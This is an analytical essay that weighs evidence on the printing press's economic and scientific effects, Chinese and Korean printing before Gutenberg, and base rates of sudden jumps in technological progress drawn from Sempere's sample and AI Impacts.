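Dittmar wanted to know whether a press made a city more prosperous. Income figures for individual cities don't exist, so he used population instead. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so they grew only by attracting migrants, who tended to go where wages and opportunities were good.

Between 1500 and 1600, cities that already had a press grew by about 20 percentage points more than cities that did not. After adjusting for other things that affect growth, including a city's size, its location on a port or river, its university and the security of property in its region, Dittmar found that a press was associated with about 21 percent more growth. In his abstract, he instead writes that print cities grew "60% faster". If a similar city without a press grew by a third over the century, 60 percent faster means growth of just over a half.

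Printers may have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city got a press. Printers travelled outward from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get one early, whatever its prospects. If nearby cities also grew faster, and distance affected growth only through printing, the press must have caused the extra growth.

Dittmar estimates that a city ten times as far from Mainz as another was about 14 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and grew about 7 percent less in the following century. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of having a press, about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale he used. His unrounded result is 0.58, which implies that a city with a press had a population 78 percent larger in 1600 than it would otherwise have had.

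Dittmar repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. Distance from Mainz was also unrelated to whether a city had a university in 1450. He acknowledges that the 78 percent figure could be too high if cities near Mainz were especially well placed to benefit from printing. Leaving out Italian cities made the estimate larger, although northern Italy was the obvious candidate for such an advantage.

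He also reports that print cities had no advantage before they got their presses. The data don't show an earlier advantage, but they don't rule one out either. Print cities grew about 7 percent more than others between 1400 and 1500, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could have been zero or more than 20 percent. The link between distance from Mainz and growth was, if anything, slightly stronger before 1500 than after, though the earlier estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, a comparison within countries pointed the other way. The fifteenth century is also an imperfect "before" period, because the average print city had had its press for 24 years by 1500.

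The table gives another set of Dittmar's estimates, converted here to percentages, for 202 cities whose populations are known in every century from 1300 to 1800. Each percentage is how much more print cities grew than other cities over the century, relative to the difference in growth between the two groups from 1300 to 1400.

| Century | All cities | Seaports only | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
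| 1400–1500 | 9% | 31% | −4% |
| 1500–1600 | 40% | 300% | 11% |
| 1600–1700 | 14% | 108% | −1% |
| 1700–1800 | 21% | 132% | 0% |

For all cities together, only the sixteenth-century figure is statistically significant. The benefit also came almost entirely from seaports, and only 16 seaports in the sample had a press. An effect of 300 percent, which means four times the population, is hard to attribute to printing alone. Dittmar found that leaving out England, and so London, made little difference to his main results. Ports were also less likely than other cities to have a press (36 percent compared with 43 percent).

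His explanation is that printing spread commercial skills, which were worth most where goods could travel cheaply by water. The first known printed book on mathematics, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550. In *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (2013), Dittmar tested the explanation using the early deaths of printers, which drew rival firms into a city and raised its output of books. He found that city growth was particularly associated with local access to merchants' manuals.

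Printing such books would give a city an advantage only if they stayed close to home. In contracts from the late 1500s, transport over the roughly 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers raised the price of a book by 20 percent, a real but not prohibitive cost. Dittmar's argument relies more on pamphlets, price lists and other local printing, and on the meetings of scholars, merchants and craftsmen in printers' workshops. He found that the number of book editions per inhabitant had little or no association with city growth. This fits the idea that cheap local printing mattered most, but it also means that cities with more printing, as far as it can be measured, did not clearly grow more.

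Economists have not detected an effect of the press on the productivity or income of whole countries. Clark judged its economic effect "unmeasurably small" because books were such a small part of the economy. Dittmar thinks the benefits reached other trades through skills and ideas, and calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century. The calculation assumes that cities with presses did not take people from cities without them. Dittmar offers evidence for this, but it is a strong assumption because cities grew by migration. If a merchant moved from a city without a press to one with a press, the gap between them would widen while Europe's urban population stayed the same.

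### Professors' pay

Professors depended on books for their living, so printing should have affected them sooner than it affected city populations. Dittmar's preliminary draft *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019) analyses about 7,000 salary records from seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599, and compares the salaries with the wages of skilled building workers.

The average professor earned 1.7 times a craftsman's wage in the first quarter of the fifteenth century and 1.9 times in the third. The ratio jumped to 2.9 in the last quarter and reached 3.5 by the early sixteenth century. The median professor earned about as much as a craftsman before printing and twice as much by the 1530s. The ratio of craftsmen's wages to unskilled workers' wages hardly changed.

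The timing of the jump in the pay ratio fits the spread of printing well. Presses reached Rome in 1467, Venice in 1469, Florence, Milan and Bologna in 1471, and Padua in 1472. AI Impacts' calculation makes the jump a large discontinuity. The ratio had been growing by about a quarter of a percent a year, so the jump after 1475 equals about 156 years of earlier growth, or 131 after subtracting the 25 years that passed. But the baseline has only three points, and the mix of universities in the data changes. The Florentine records, for example, end in 1463.

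Because presses reached the Italian university cities within a few years of each other, Dittmar has no comparable universities without printing, and he can't use distance from Mainz as he did for city growth. He has to compare salaries before and after printing arrived, so anything else that changed in Italy around 1475 could also have raised them.

Dittmar's best evidence is the difference between subjects. Average pay in science, which here includes medicine, mathematics, astronomy and natural philosophy, rose from 2.1 times a craftsman's wage before 1475 to 3.9 times afterwards. In other subjects it rose from 1.8 to 2.9 times. Comparing professors at the same university in the same period, he estimates that science professors' pay rose about 25 percent relative to their colleagues'. The share of science courses, which had been stable or falling, began to rise. An Italian professor who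 published another scientific or mathematical work could expect a pay rise of over 60 percent, though few professors in the data published while their salaries were on record.

Before printing, universities had been giving the largest pay increases to teachers of rhetoric, poetry and classical languages, as part of the movement known as humanism. This trend weakened after printing arrived. Printers had produced so many of the humanists' favourite texts that they faced a glut by 1472, which gave them a reason to try other subjects. Dittmar concludes that the rise of science was an unintended result of printing, which would mean that the press changed the direction of a trend rather than just speeding it up.

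Other historians see a more gradual development, and some trace European science to the universities and legal institutions of the thirteenth century. DeLong (2026), in *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, lists printing as one of several mutually reinforcing causes, along with competition among divided elites, the work of instrument makers and a religious climate that often favoured the study of nature. Dittmar replies that if the medieval foundations had been enough, scientific pay and teaching should have been growing before 1450, and at these Italian universities they were not. That is a good argument against medieval institutions as the whole cause, but DeLong could still be right, since printing may have worked only because the other causes were in place. Dittmar himself finds that scientific activity grew most in places that combined printing with universities and competing states.

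The pay gap between science and other subjects opened at different times in different faculties. In the arts faculties, which taught mathematics and astronomy as well as poetry, teachers of science and of other subjects earned similar amounts until the early 1500s. The database in *Seeds of Knowledge* (Curtis and de la Croix, 2025), which traces the fields of European academics from 1000 to 1800, may allow a wider check on the timing.

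The best-known scientific results came much later than the rise in pay. Copernicus and Vesalius published their major books in 1543. In 1610 Galileo told a Medici secretary that he had rushed his telescope discoveries into print for fear that someone else would make them first. Printing clearly affected Galileo's decisions, but this was 160 years after Gutenberg started his business.

### Eisenstein and Johns

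Elizabeth Eisenstein made the most influential case that printing caused a revolution. In an early article, she called it an "invisible revolution" of the late fifteenth century, and she developed the argument in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She complained that historians all agreed printing was important but did not say what its consequences were. She proposed that it changed the character of the Italian Renaissance and was among the causes of the Reformation and modern science. History News Network makes the cruder claim that the press essentially led to the Renaissance.

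Elizabeth Eisenstein's argument rests on three properties of print. The first is reach, since printers could put many copies of a text into many places at once. The second is standardisation, which let readers in different cities work from practically the same text. The third, which she called typographical fixity, is the most important for her account of science. Scribes add mistakes each time they copy a text, so knowledge tends to decay as it spreads. A printed edition preserves a text in hundreds of copies, and scholars who find errors can correct them in the next edition. She called fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted on the website A Working Library), because without it each generation would have to spend its time recovering fragments of earlier work.

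Eisenstein limited her claims to Latin-reading elites in a few regions of Western Europe, and she rejected single-cause explanations. Critics still accused her of technological determinism and of exaggerating how sudden the change was.

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study of printing and science in early modern England, Adrian Johns argued against the idea that technology determines its own effects. His main objection was that fixity is not a property of the machine. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes him as saying that the power to preserve texts belongs to "printing put to use in particular ways". Early readers could not assume that a printed book was accurate, complete or even by the author on the title page. Printers, booksellers and scholars had to build trust in printed books over a long time, through their conduct and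 institutions.

Eisenstein used the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe to show what fixity could do for science, while Johns emphasised how hard Brahe had to struggle to control the printing and distribution of his own work. Dittmar's account of piracy gives earlier evidence for Johns's view. In 1496 a witness told the Venetian authorities that printers were stealing proofs from a rival's workers and using many presses to get the pirated edition out first. If buyers couldn't tell which edition was better, printing had produced more copies of the text without making it reliable.

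The problem of trust affected even the history of printing. *Johns 1998*, Trettien's reading notes on Johns's book, describes Johns's account of old quarrels over who invented the press, in which Laurens Coster of Haarlem was one of the candidates. Writers in these quarrels were also arguing about who could be trusted to write about printing, and their evidence was printed too.

The two historians debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002. In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Eisenstein (2002) said that they agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but she accused Johns of treating the shift from manuscript to print as inconsequential. She also objected that he conflated the spread of printing shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialisation of printing four centuries later. In *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) replied that the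 beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history. He wanted to supplement her book, not replace it, by explaining how print had acquired the qualities that she took for granted.

Eisenstein and Johns agreed that the press mattered, but disagreed about how much of its effect came with the machine and how much people had to build afterwards. According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field came to think that Johns had discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Stallybrass himself argues that the revolutionary effects of printing were even stronger than she proposed.

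Johns later praised David McKitterick's *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order* (2003) as part of a growing revisionist literature. He describes the book's target as the popular idea of a "printing revolution", which seems intuitive and is hard to dislodge. One reason to doubt it is that people kept writing books by hand. Nearly as many dated manuscripts survive from the late 1480s as from the late 1420s, although output had collapsed from its peak in the 1460s. Many readers also had no printed books. Thomas Platter, a Swiss schoolmaster, recalled that when he was a pupil in the early 1500s, nine lecturers taught at the same hour in one room and nobody had a printed text. The teacher dictated the work, and students carried home thick books of notes, so they were still doing part of the copying that printing was supposed to have abolished.

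### Quick effects and slow ones

The press first affected people whose work depended on books. Within about a generation of 1450, Italian printers had flooded their first market, scribes were losing commissions and professors' salaries were rising. Its effect on cities was far slower. If Dittmar's estimates are right, a press added between 0.2 and 0.6 percent a year to a city's population in the sixteenth century, too little for a town council to notice. The population figures are a hundred years apart, so we can't tell from them whether the effect began suddenly. If Johns is right, trust in print took even longer to develop and depended on more than printers.

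The cost of copying an edition can fall abruptly in one workshop while most of Europe carries on as before, so the slow effects of printing are not evidence against a discontinuity in that cost. The effects took time because printers needed capital, paper and trained workers, and their customers had to learn to read. Other technologies have had similar lags. Dittmar notes that economists found no productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s.

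Slow effects count against a discontinuity in the commenter's sense. The commenter cared about abruptness mainly because it leaves rulers, churches and rival trades no time to respond, and a change that takes a century gives them that time. Slow effects are harder to attribute to the press, because the sixteenth century also brought the Reformation, trade with the Americas and long wars.

The Reformation is the best example of an abrupt effect, though Martin Luther circulated his theses against the Church in 1517, 67 years after Gutenberg's business began. Luther's pamphlets made him the first best-selling author. Dittmar and Seabold, in an article for the LSE, use the wording of book titles to measure how Protestant or Catholic German religious printing was, and find that the content shifted after 1517. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers had been competing just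 before Luther appeared. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws establishing public schooling and poor relief.

Luther and his printers had found a new use for existing presses. For the Catholic authorities in Germany, the change was sudden and required them to make decisions. But the technology itself was hardly changing. Dittmar describes printing as largely unchanged between 1500 and 1800.

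## Printing in China and Korea before Gutenberg

By 1450 craftsmen in East Asia had been printing for about eight centuries. They began in China in the seventh century, under the Tang dynasty (618–907), by carving whole pages into wooden blocks. The oldest printed book that carries a date, a copy of a Buddhist text called the *Diamond Sutra*, is from 868.

Cheng, Stasavage and Wang (2023) argue in *The Written Word and the Development of the State* that Buddhist monks took the first steps in printing because they competed with Taoists and Confucians for patrons under the Tang. Buddhists also regarded spreading the scriptures in writing as a sacred act. The Catholic Church in medieval Europe had no such competition and saw no need for most people to read the Bible, so hand copying was enough.

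To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures. Those with more Buddhist monasteries before 845 were more likely to have printing centres and government-supported schools under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127). They also produced more top graduates of the civil service examinations from families that had produced none for five generations. The pattern appears only in prefectures that escaped an emperor's persecution of Buddhists in the 840s. Cheng and colleagues call their results suggestive.

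They also say that medieval Europe had the techniques and materials for block printing. This claim is doubtful for paper, which European mills did not produce in quantity until the 1300s. Printing on parchment would have saved too little to be worth the trouble, regardless of what the Church wanted.

### Carving a page or setting it

To make a block, a copyist wrote out a page on thin paper, and a carver pasted it face down on a smooth plank, so that the writing showed through in reverse. The carver then cut away the wood around the strokes. A printer inked the block, laid a sheet over it and rubbed the back with a dry brush, which required no press. Rubbing worked for only one side of a sheet, whereas Gutenberg could print on both, according to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023).

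In the 1040s an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type out of baked clay. The scholar Shen Kuo described the process in 1088. Bi Sheng cut each character in soft clay, hardened it in a fire, and stood the pieces in an iron frame on a layer of resin, wax and paper ash. He heated the layer to soften it and pressed the characters level, and the layer held them in place once it cooled. He used two frames, setting one page while he printed another. Shen thought the method clumsy for two or three copies but marvellously quick for hundreds or thousands.

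Chinese printers later used wooden and metal type too. In 1161 the government used pieces of metal type to print identifying codes on paper money. But most Chinese printers kept carving blocks until the nineteenth century, and the reason lies in how the costs add up. For one page of text, over all the copies anyone ever prints of it:

cost with blocks = carving + copies × cost of one more copy

cost with type = share of the font + (setting × number of printings) + copies × cost of one more copy

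A working Chinese font could run to more than 200,000 pieces, so it had to print many more pages to pay for itself than a font for a small alphabet. To use invented prices, if carving a page costs 100 units and setting it in type costs 20, type saves 80 units a page. An alphabetic font that costs 2,000 units then pays for itself after 25 pages, while a Chinese font that costs 50,000 takes 625.

European printers also needed thousands of pieces of type, since one page of the Gutenberg Bible holds more than 2,000 letters, but they needed far fewer designs. Gutenberg's founders worked from about 270, while a Chinese font needed thousands, many of them for characters that a given book used once or not at all. Setting a Chinese page was also slower because the compositor had to find each character among those thousands.

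Reprinting favours blocks even if the font is free. A printer who uses type has to set the page again for each printing. After five printings, he has spent 100 units on setting, as much as it costs to carve the block. He could print every copy he hopes to sell in one run, but then he has to pay for all the paper in advance. The owner of a block can print only as many copies as customers want at the time. Monks in Tibet still keep libraries of blocks and print prayers from them as needed.

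In an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, Paul Goldin, who teaches Chinese studies at the University of Pennsylvania, and the publisher Jason Epstein discussed why type never caught on in premodern China. Goldin wrote that most Chinese publications had fairly large print runs, for which blocks were almost always cheaper, and that printers tended to use type only for huge projects. Epstein suspected that the Chinese had understood the benefits of type all too well.

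The example suggests a qualification to Goldin's explanation. Blocks are clearly cheaper than type when a large total comes from many small printings over the years. If the printer makes all the copies at once, type still saves 80 units, though the saving per copy hardly matters in a large run. Huge projects favour type because they spread the cost of the font over many pages. For the Chinese imperial encyclopedia of the 1720s, for example, palace printers set 10,000 chapters in copper type and made only about sixty copies.

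Quillette describes Chinese printing as having larger print runs and fewer titles than printing in Europe. That pattern would favour woodblocks, though woodblocks may also have helped to produce it. Once a publisher owned the blocks for a popular book, another hundred copies cost little, while a new title required carving a new set.

Japanese printers took up movable type but gave it up within fifty years, going back to blocks in the seventeenth century. Kornicki (2025), in *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth Century Japan*, compares two popular medical texts that printers first set in type and later carved on blocks. Japanese readers relied on glosses, small signs printed beside the main characters to help them read the text. A carver could cut a gloss anywhere on the page, while a compositor would have had to fit tiny extra pieces of type between the columns. Kornicki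 thinks this was surely why printers went back to blocks. If so, the size of the font was not the main problem in Japan.

In *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, the economist Luis Angeles (2016) models the choice between block printing and movable type, and concludes that block printing was the rational choice for commercial publishers in China. The model also predicts when Chinese printers would use type, and its predictions closely match the occasions when they did. Angeles finds that block printing did not make printing more expensive in China, so it can't explain why China produced fewer books than Europe. These findings come from a model, not from printers' accounts, but the match with the historical record is a reason to trust it.

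### Metal type in Korea

Korean printers went further with metal type than anyone else before Gutenberg. *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West* (Hippe, 2015) draws on the historian Sohn to explain why they started. In 1127 the Chinese court fled south, and Korea lost most of its supply of imported books. In the same year, a struggle for the Korean throne destroyed part of the royal library. The wood that Chinese carvers normally used was scarce in Korea, but metal and skilled metalworkers were not. Sohn thinks Koreans most probably began casting type after 1127, and certainly before the Mongol invasions began in 1231.

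The firmest evidence of early metal movable type in Korea is the *Jikji*, a Buddhist book that printers at Heungdeok Temple produced in 1377. It is the oldest surviving book printed this way and is 78 years older than the Gutenberg Bible.

The Chosŏn dynasty, which ruled from 1392, controlled printing. Its foundry developed the technique, officials suppressed private printing, and Confucian scholars disapproved of selling books at all. Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in European cities fell by a quarter when another printing firm arrived, but in Korea no rival firm could legally enter the market.

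King Sejong's new Korean alphabet was ready in 1443, so Korea had both metal type and an alphabet by the time Gutenberg started his business. One of Sejong's aims was to help ordinary people understand legal proceedings. Members of the elite objected that people who could read easily might criticise the government and stop studying the classics. Chinese characters remained the main script for official printing.

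The Korean alphabet would also have helped printers less than a European might expect, because its letters are grouped into square blocks, one for each syllable, and a printer needed a piece of type for each block. Hippe counts 2,350 possible pieces, about a hundred times the 24 letters of a European printer, but Gutenberg used 270 designs, which reduces the difference to about ninefold. Sohn thinks type could have had as much effect in Korea as it did in the West if people had used the alphabet, but that seems optimistic given the royal monopoly.

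### Was 1450 an overhang?

Sempere originally explained the jump of 1450 as the result of an overhang, an ability that people have built up for one purpose and that yields sudden progress when they use it for another. On this account, Chinese printers had worked on the hard problem of printing thousands of characters, and printing suddenly became much more efficient when Europeans applied similar methods to the Latin alphabet.

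A reader replied that this was extremely unlikely, because Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact and their methods differed in many important details. The reader added that Gutenberg's most important innovation, mass-producing type from a matrix with special lead alloys, had no Chinese precedent, and that economic conditions also differed because water-powered mills had given Europe cheap paper. Sempere answered that the reader was probably right and that he had not looked into it much. He kept the rating of "Big", which did not depend on the explanation.

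The argument against contact with East Asia is strong for movable type but weaker for printing in general. In 1294 the Mongol rulers of Persia printed paper money at Tabriz, on the Chinese model, and European travellers brought home descriptions of Chinese paper money. The idea of printing from blocks could have reached Europe this way well before 1400. Hippe lists movable type with paper among the Chinese inventions on which the European press relied. Historians can trace paper from China through the Muslim world to Spain and Italy, but they have not found a similar route for type, or any document or tool connecting a Korean or Chinese type-maker with Mainz.

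How far Gutenberg's type casting differed from Korean practice depends on which method he used. A fifteenth-century Korean account describes founders pressing carved wooden characters into fine sand and pouring bronze into the hollows. They had to make a new mould for each casting, so if Gutenberg used permanent copper matrices, his method was new compared with Korea's too. If Needham and Agüera y Arcas are right that he cast letters in sand, his method was much closer to the Korean one. That similarity would still not be good evidence of contact, because a goldsmith in Mainz had plenty of opportunity to learn about temporary moulds without help from Korea.

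Cheap paper explains why Europeans began to print books in the fifteenth century rather than the twelfth. It doesn't explain the difference between Europe and China, where people had by then been making paper for more than a thousand years.

Angeles's result is a separate objection that would apply even if Gutenberg had owned a Korean font. Sempere's explanation assumes that the Chinese script had been holding printing back. If Chinese printers could avoid the script's difficulties by carving blocks, at no extra cost, the Latin alphabet had little room to raise productivity. The alphabet made type a better choice than blocks, but it did not necessarily make European printing cheaper than Chinese printing.

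The case for an overhang is stronger within each region. Chinese carvers learned their trade on Buddhist texts, and later publishers used the same skills to make cheap books for examination candidates. Cheng and colleagues compare this reuse to a trait that evolves for one purpose and then serves another, though they do not show that the change was sudden. In Europe, mills were making paper for scribes and merchants, and winemakers were pressing grapes with screw presses, before printers needed either.

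### How old was the technology?

Whether 1450 came early in a technology's life depends on what the technology is. The table gives the main candidates.

| Technology | First known use | Years before 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Printing from carved blocks | China, 7th century | about 800 |
| Movable type | China, 1040s | about 400 |
| Metal type | China, 1161 | 289 |
| Books printed with metal type | Korea, 1377 at the latest | at least 73 |
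| Type cast from a reusable matrix | Europe, 1450s or 1460s | none |

If the technology is printing, it was already old by 1450, so Sempere does not count the press as a discontinuity at the technology's beginning. In a comment in his table, he notes his surprise that Gutenberg did not invent the press. Movable type was also centuries old by 1450, and cast metal type was at least 73 years old, unless we count only the European kind.

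If the technology is defined as type cast from a reusable matrix, it began in or around 1450. Western Europe's total book output, a fair measure of its effect, jumped around 1470, so by this definition the discontinuity came early in the technology's life.

But this reasoning would make almost any jump look early, because it defines the technology as whatever caused the jump. A classification is informative only if someone chose the categories before looking for jumps. Sempere took his categories from a list on Wikipedia, where the category is the whole history of printing.

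### Counting the world's books

AI Impacts measured book production in Western Europe, where output rose 6.4-fold from the fourteenth century to the fifteenth, giving a discontinuity of 180 years. Including books made elsewhere would make the rise smaller, because printing in Mainz did not increase output in Hangzhou or Cairo, but it would not necessarily make the discontinuity smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world outside Western Europe produced ten million books in the fourteenth century, and that AI Impacts' figures for Western Europe are correct. If output outside Western Europe grew at the same rate in the fifteenth century as it had since the sixth, the size of the discontinuity depends on that rate.

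| Growth outside Western Europe | Rise in world output, 14th to 15th century | Discontinuity in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 104 years, as in Western Europe | 2.9-fold | about 60 years |
| Doubling every 200 years | 2.5-fold | about 145 years |
| No growth | 2.2-fold | about 2,500 years |

The last row has the smallest rise but by far the largest discontinuity, because the earlier trend is so slow. Zero growth is unrealistic, since block printing must have increased Chinese output at some point. If the rest of the world's output grew as fast as Western Europe's and exceeded about 3.9 million books in the fourteenth century, the discontinuity is less than a hundred years and so no longer large. That threshold is only 1.4 times Western Europe's output.

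*The Production and Circulation of Manuscripts and Printed Books in China* (Xu, 2013) compares long-term trends in Chinese manuscripts and printed books from about 581 to 1840 with Europe's. Xu concludes that human capital, meaning people's education and skills, probably grew more slowly in China than in Europe. In the published version, whose abstract appears in medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, Xu attributes this to centralised censorship. If Chinese book production also grew slowly before 1450, the lower rows of the table are more relevant than the top one.

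But combining Chinese and European totals would be difficult. Lin (2013) warns that the technology and economics of block printing were very different from those of metal type. Buringh and Van Zanden's method of assuming an average print run is much harder to apply to Chinese books, because the owner of the blocks could print a few dozen copies at a time for decades. A world total would also need to include manuscripts from the Muslim world, India and elsewhere.

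The cost of a copy might give a clearer answer than the number of books. If carved blocks were about as cheap for Chinese texts as type was for European ones, copying costs in China fell steeply centuries before Gutenberg. The world's lowest cost of reproducing a long text would then have dropped sharply under the Tang or the Song, and might have changed little in 1450. To check this, a researcher would need to know what Chinese copyists and block carvers charged for the same text.

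## Printing in a sample of fifty technologies

How surprising a jump in 1450 should be depends on how often technologies jumped. Estimating that requires a group of technologies chosen without regard to whether they jumped. In 2020 Sempere took fifty entries from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. The list includes nuclear weapons and printing alongside roller coasters, condoms and perpetual motion machines. Sempere treats it as roughly random, but allows that the editors may have favoured technologies familiar in English-speaking countries.

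Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged for himself whether it had ever had a discontinuity and how large it was. Unlike AI Impacts, he didn't need a series of figures, so he could include technologies that nobody has measured. But his sizes don't correspond to any number of years, and he sometimes knew little about the subject, as he admits in his notes on chromatography, bladed weapons and automation.

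He concluded that 19 of the fifty technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. The table shows how he rated the sizes of the discontinuities.

| Rating | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors, PCR (a method of copying DNA) |
| Medium | 9 | including glass, railways, the steam engine and clocks |
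| Small | 11 | including paper, submarines, candles and the telescope |
| Probably none | 18 | including ceramics, photography, the telephone and roller coasters |

Twelve out of fifty is 24 percent. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent, even if every rating is right. The twelve are also not fully independent. Sempere's most concrete example of a jump in radio is the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and he counts the transistor separately. Rockets and spaceflight overlap in the same way.

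### From twelve to four

Sempere guessed that closer investigation would show only a third of his twelve discontinuities to be both large and robust, or about four of the fifty technologies (8 percent). The one-third figure comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of their 38 trends (32 percent).

The 32 percent is high because the researchers searched for jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they also had around fifty suggestions left to examine or finish examining.

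A commenter on Sempere's study, apparently one of the AI Impacts researchers, explained how the two samples are related. AI Impacts looked briefly at technologies that people had suggested and studied those that still seemed promising. The 32 percent is the share of these that turned out to have a large, robust discontinuity. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of ordinary technologies that would look promising. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent, which is Sempere's four in fifty.

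The commenter still suspected that this was too high. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's fifty technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausibly big. Three of those seven (43 percent) had a large and robust discontinuity. But some of the categories, such as robotics, are very broad. A category that contains hundreds of technologies will probably have a jump somewhere, even if jumps in individual technologies are rare.

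Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to say much. If the true share were 32 percent, three out of eight would occur 27 percent of the time, and two out of eight 28 percent. He also divided his fifty technologies into 21 broad ones and 29 narrower ones, and 24 percent of each group had a big discontinuity. Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad group, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent. This is some evidence that breadth does not explain the big discontinuities, but it is based on only five cases in the broad group and seven in the narrower one, and Sempere made both sets of judgements himself.

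Printing can't be one of the four technologies behind the 8 percent figure, because AI Impacts studied it and did not judge its discontinuities robust. Using that figure therefore means dropping the press from the list, which would remove the sample's only big discontinuity from before the nineteenth century.

### How long the twelve took

Sempere also estimated how long a technology exists before its first big discontinuity. He gives an average of 1,055 years from the technology's first mention, and lists shorter waits that start no earlier than 1750. He does not match the waits to technologies, but readers can do so using the starting dates in the database.

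| Technology | First mention | Big discontinuity | Wait in years | Wait from 1750 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 2000 BC | 1850 | 3,850 | 100 |
| Aviation | 630 BC | 1902 | 2,532 | 152 |
| Printing | 1000 BC | 1450 | 2,450 | left out |
| Aluminium | 500 BC | 1886 | 2,386 | 136 |
| Rockets | 969 | 1888 | 919 | 138 |
| Cars | 1672 | 1913 | 241 | 163 |
| Spaceflight | 1865 | 1957 | 92 | 92 |
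| Radio | 1892 | 1957 | 65 | 65 |
| Radar | 1887 | 1934 | 47 | 47 |
| Transistors | 1925 | 1957 | 32 | 32 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1914 | 1945 | 31 | 31 |
| PCR | 1971 | 1984 | 13 | 13 |
| **Average** | | | **1,055** | **88** |

The reconstructed waits reproduce both of Sempere's averages, so the dates are probably the ones he used, give or take a year. The date for rocketry is odd. Sempere's database lists Hale rockets as the first big jump, and William Hale patented these spinning rockets in 1844. But the wait of 138 years points to 1888, around the time of the de Laval nozzle, which Sempere lists second. With the 1844 date, the next big discontinuity after printing is in rocketry rather than petroleum, and the gap after 1450 shrinks only from 400 years to 394.

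Almost none of these technologies had a wait near the average of 1,055 years. Petroleum, aviation, printing and aluminium account for 89 percent of the total waiting time, and the median wait is about 167 years. The criteria for starting dates are also loose. Aluminium's wait is counted from 500 BC, though nobody isolated the metal until the 1820s. The waits for spaceflight and nuclear weapons are counted from the years when Jules Verne published a novel about a flight to the Moon and H. G. Wells published one about atomic bombs, so a first mention can apparently be fictional.

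Dividing one by 1,055 gives a chance of about 0.1 percent a year. Sempere didn't trust this figure, because several of the technologies have histories going back thousands of years. The earliest big discontinuity in his sample was printing and the next was petroleum, so he inferred that discontinuities were uncommon for a period. He therefore left out printing and counted each wait from 1750, the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, or from the first mention of the technology if that came later. The remaining eleven waits add up to 969 years and average 88, which gives a chance of about 1.1 percent a year.

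For five of the eleven technologies, the wait is just the number of years from 1750 to the jump. Counting from 1800 instead would shorten each of these waits by fifty years, lower the average to 65 years, and raise the yearly chance to 1.5 percent. The 1 percent figure also assumes that the chance is the same every year. Sempere mentions other possibilities, such as a minimum wait after an invention, or different odds for the inventor's generation and later ones.

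### Counting the technologies that never jumped

The 88-year average includes only technologies that had a big discontinuity, which makes jumps look more frequent than they are. Suppose four technologies existed in 1750. One jumps after 90 years, and the other three do not jump in the 270 years to 2020. Counting only the technology that jumped gives an average wait of 90 years, which suggests a chance of 1.1 percent a year. But the four technologies had one jump in a combined 90 + 3 × 270 = 900 years, so the rate was 0.11 percent a year.

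Sempere's sample looks much like this example. By the database's dates, the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity existed for a combined total of about 8,600 years between 1750 and 2020. A few have no date of first mention, so this estimate uses other dates from the same row. Adding the 969 years from the eleven technologies with a big discontinuity gives about 9,500 years. Eleven big discontinuities in 9,500 years is a rate of 0.12 percent a year, about a tenth of the rate for the eleven alone.

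A 1.1 percent yearly chance of a big discontinuity is too high for technologies in general. Leaving out printing, 29 of the technologies in the sample existed by 1750. If each had faced that chance every year since, only one or two would have reached 2020 without a big discontinuity, but 24 did.

Sempere was aware of the problem, so he applied the 1 percent rate only to technologies that have a discontinuity at some point, and multiplied it by the rough 10 percent of technologies that have a large and robust one. This gives 0.1 percent a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. The result is close to the 0.12 percent above partly by luck, because his 10 percent covers only large and robust discontinuities, while the 0.12 percent covers big ones of any kind. Using his 24 percent for big discontinuities would give 0.27 percent.

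Even that figure would apply only to a young technology. If some technologies jump and others never do, each year without a jump makes it likelier that a technology never will. Suppose that 24 percent of technologies can jump, each with a 1.1 percent chance per year. After 150 years, only 18 percent of these would not yet have jumped. They would make up about 5 percent of all the technologies that had not jumped, so the yearly chance of a jump for any technology in that remaining group would be about 0.06 percent.

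AI Impacts also reports a rate of 0.1 percent a year, and Sempere noted that his 1,055-year average came out "very much like" it, but the two measure different things. AI Impacts divided the number of large, robust discontinuities in each trend by the number of years covered, then averaged the results across all trends, including those with no discontinuity. Sempere's average covers only technologies that had a discontinuity. The comparable AI Impacts figure, for trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity, is 0.2 percent a year.

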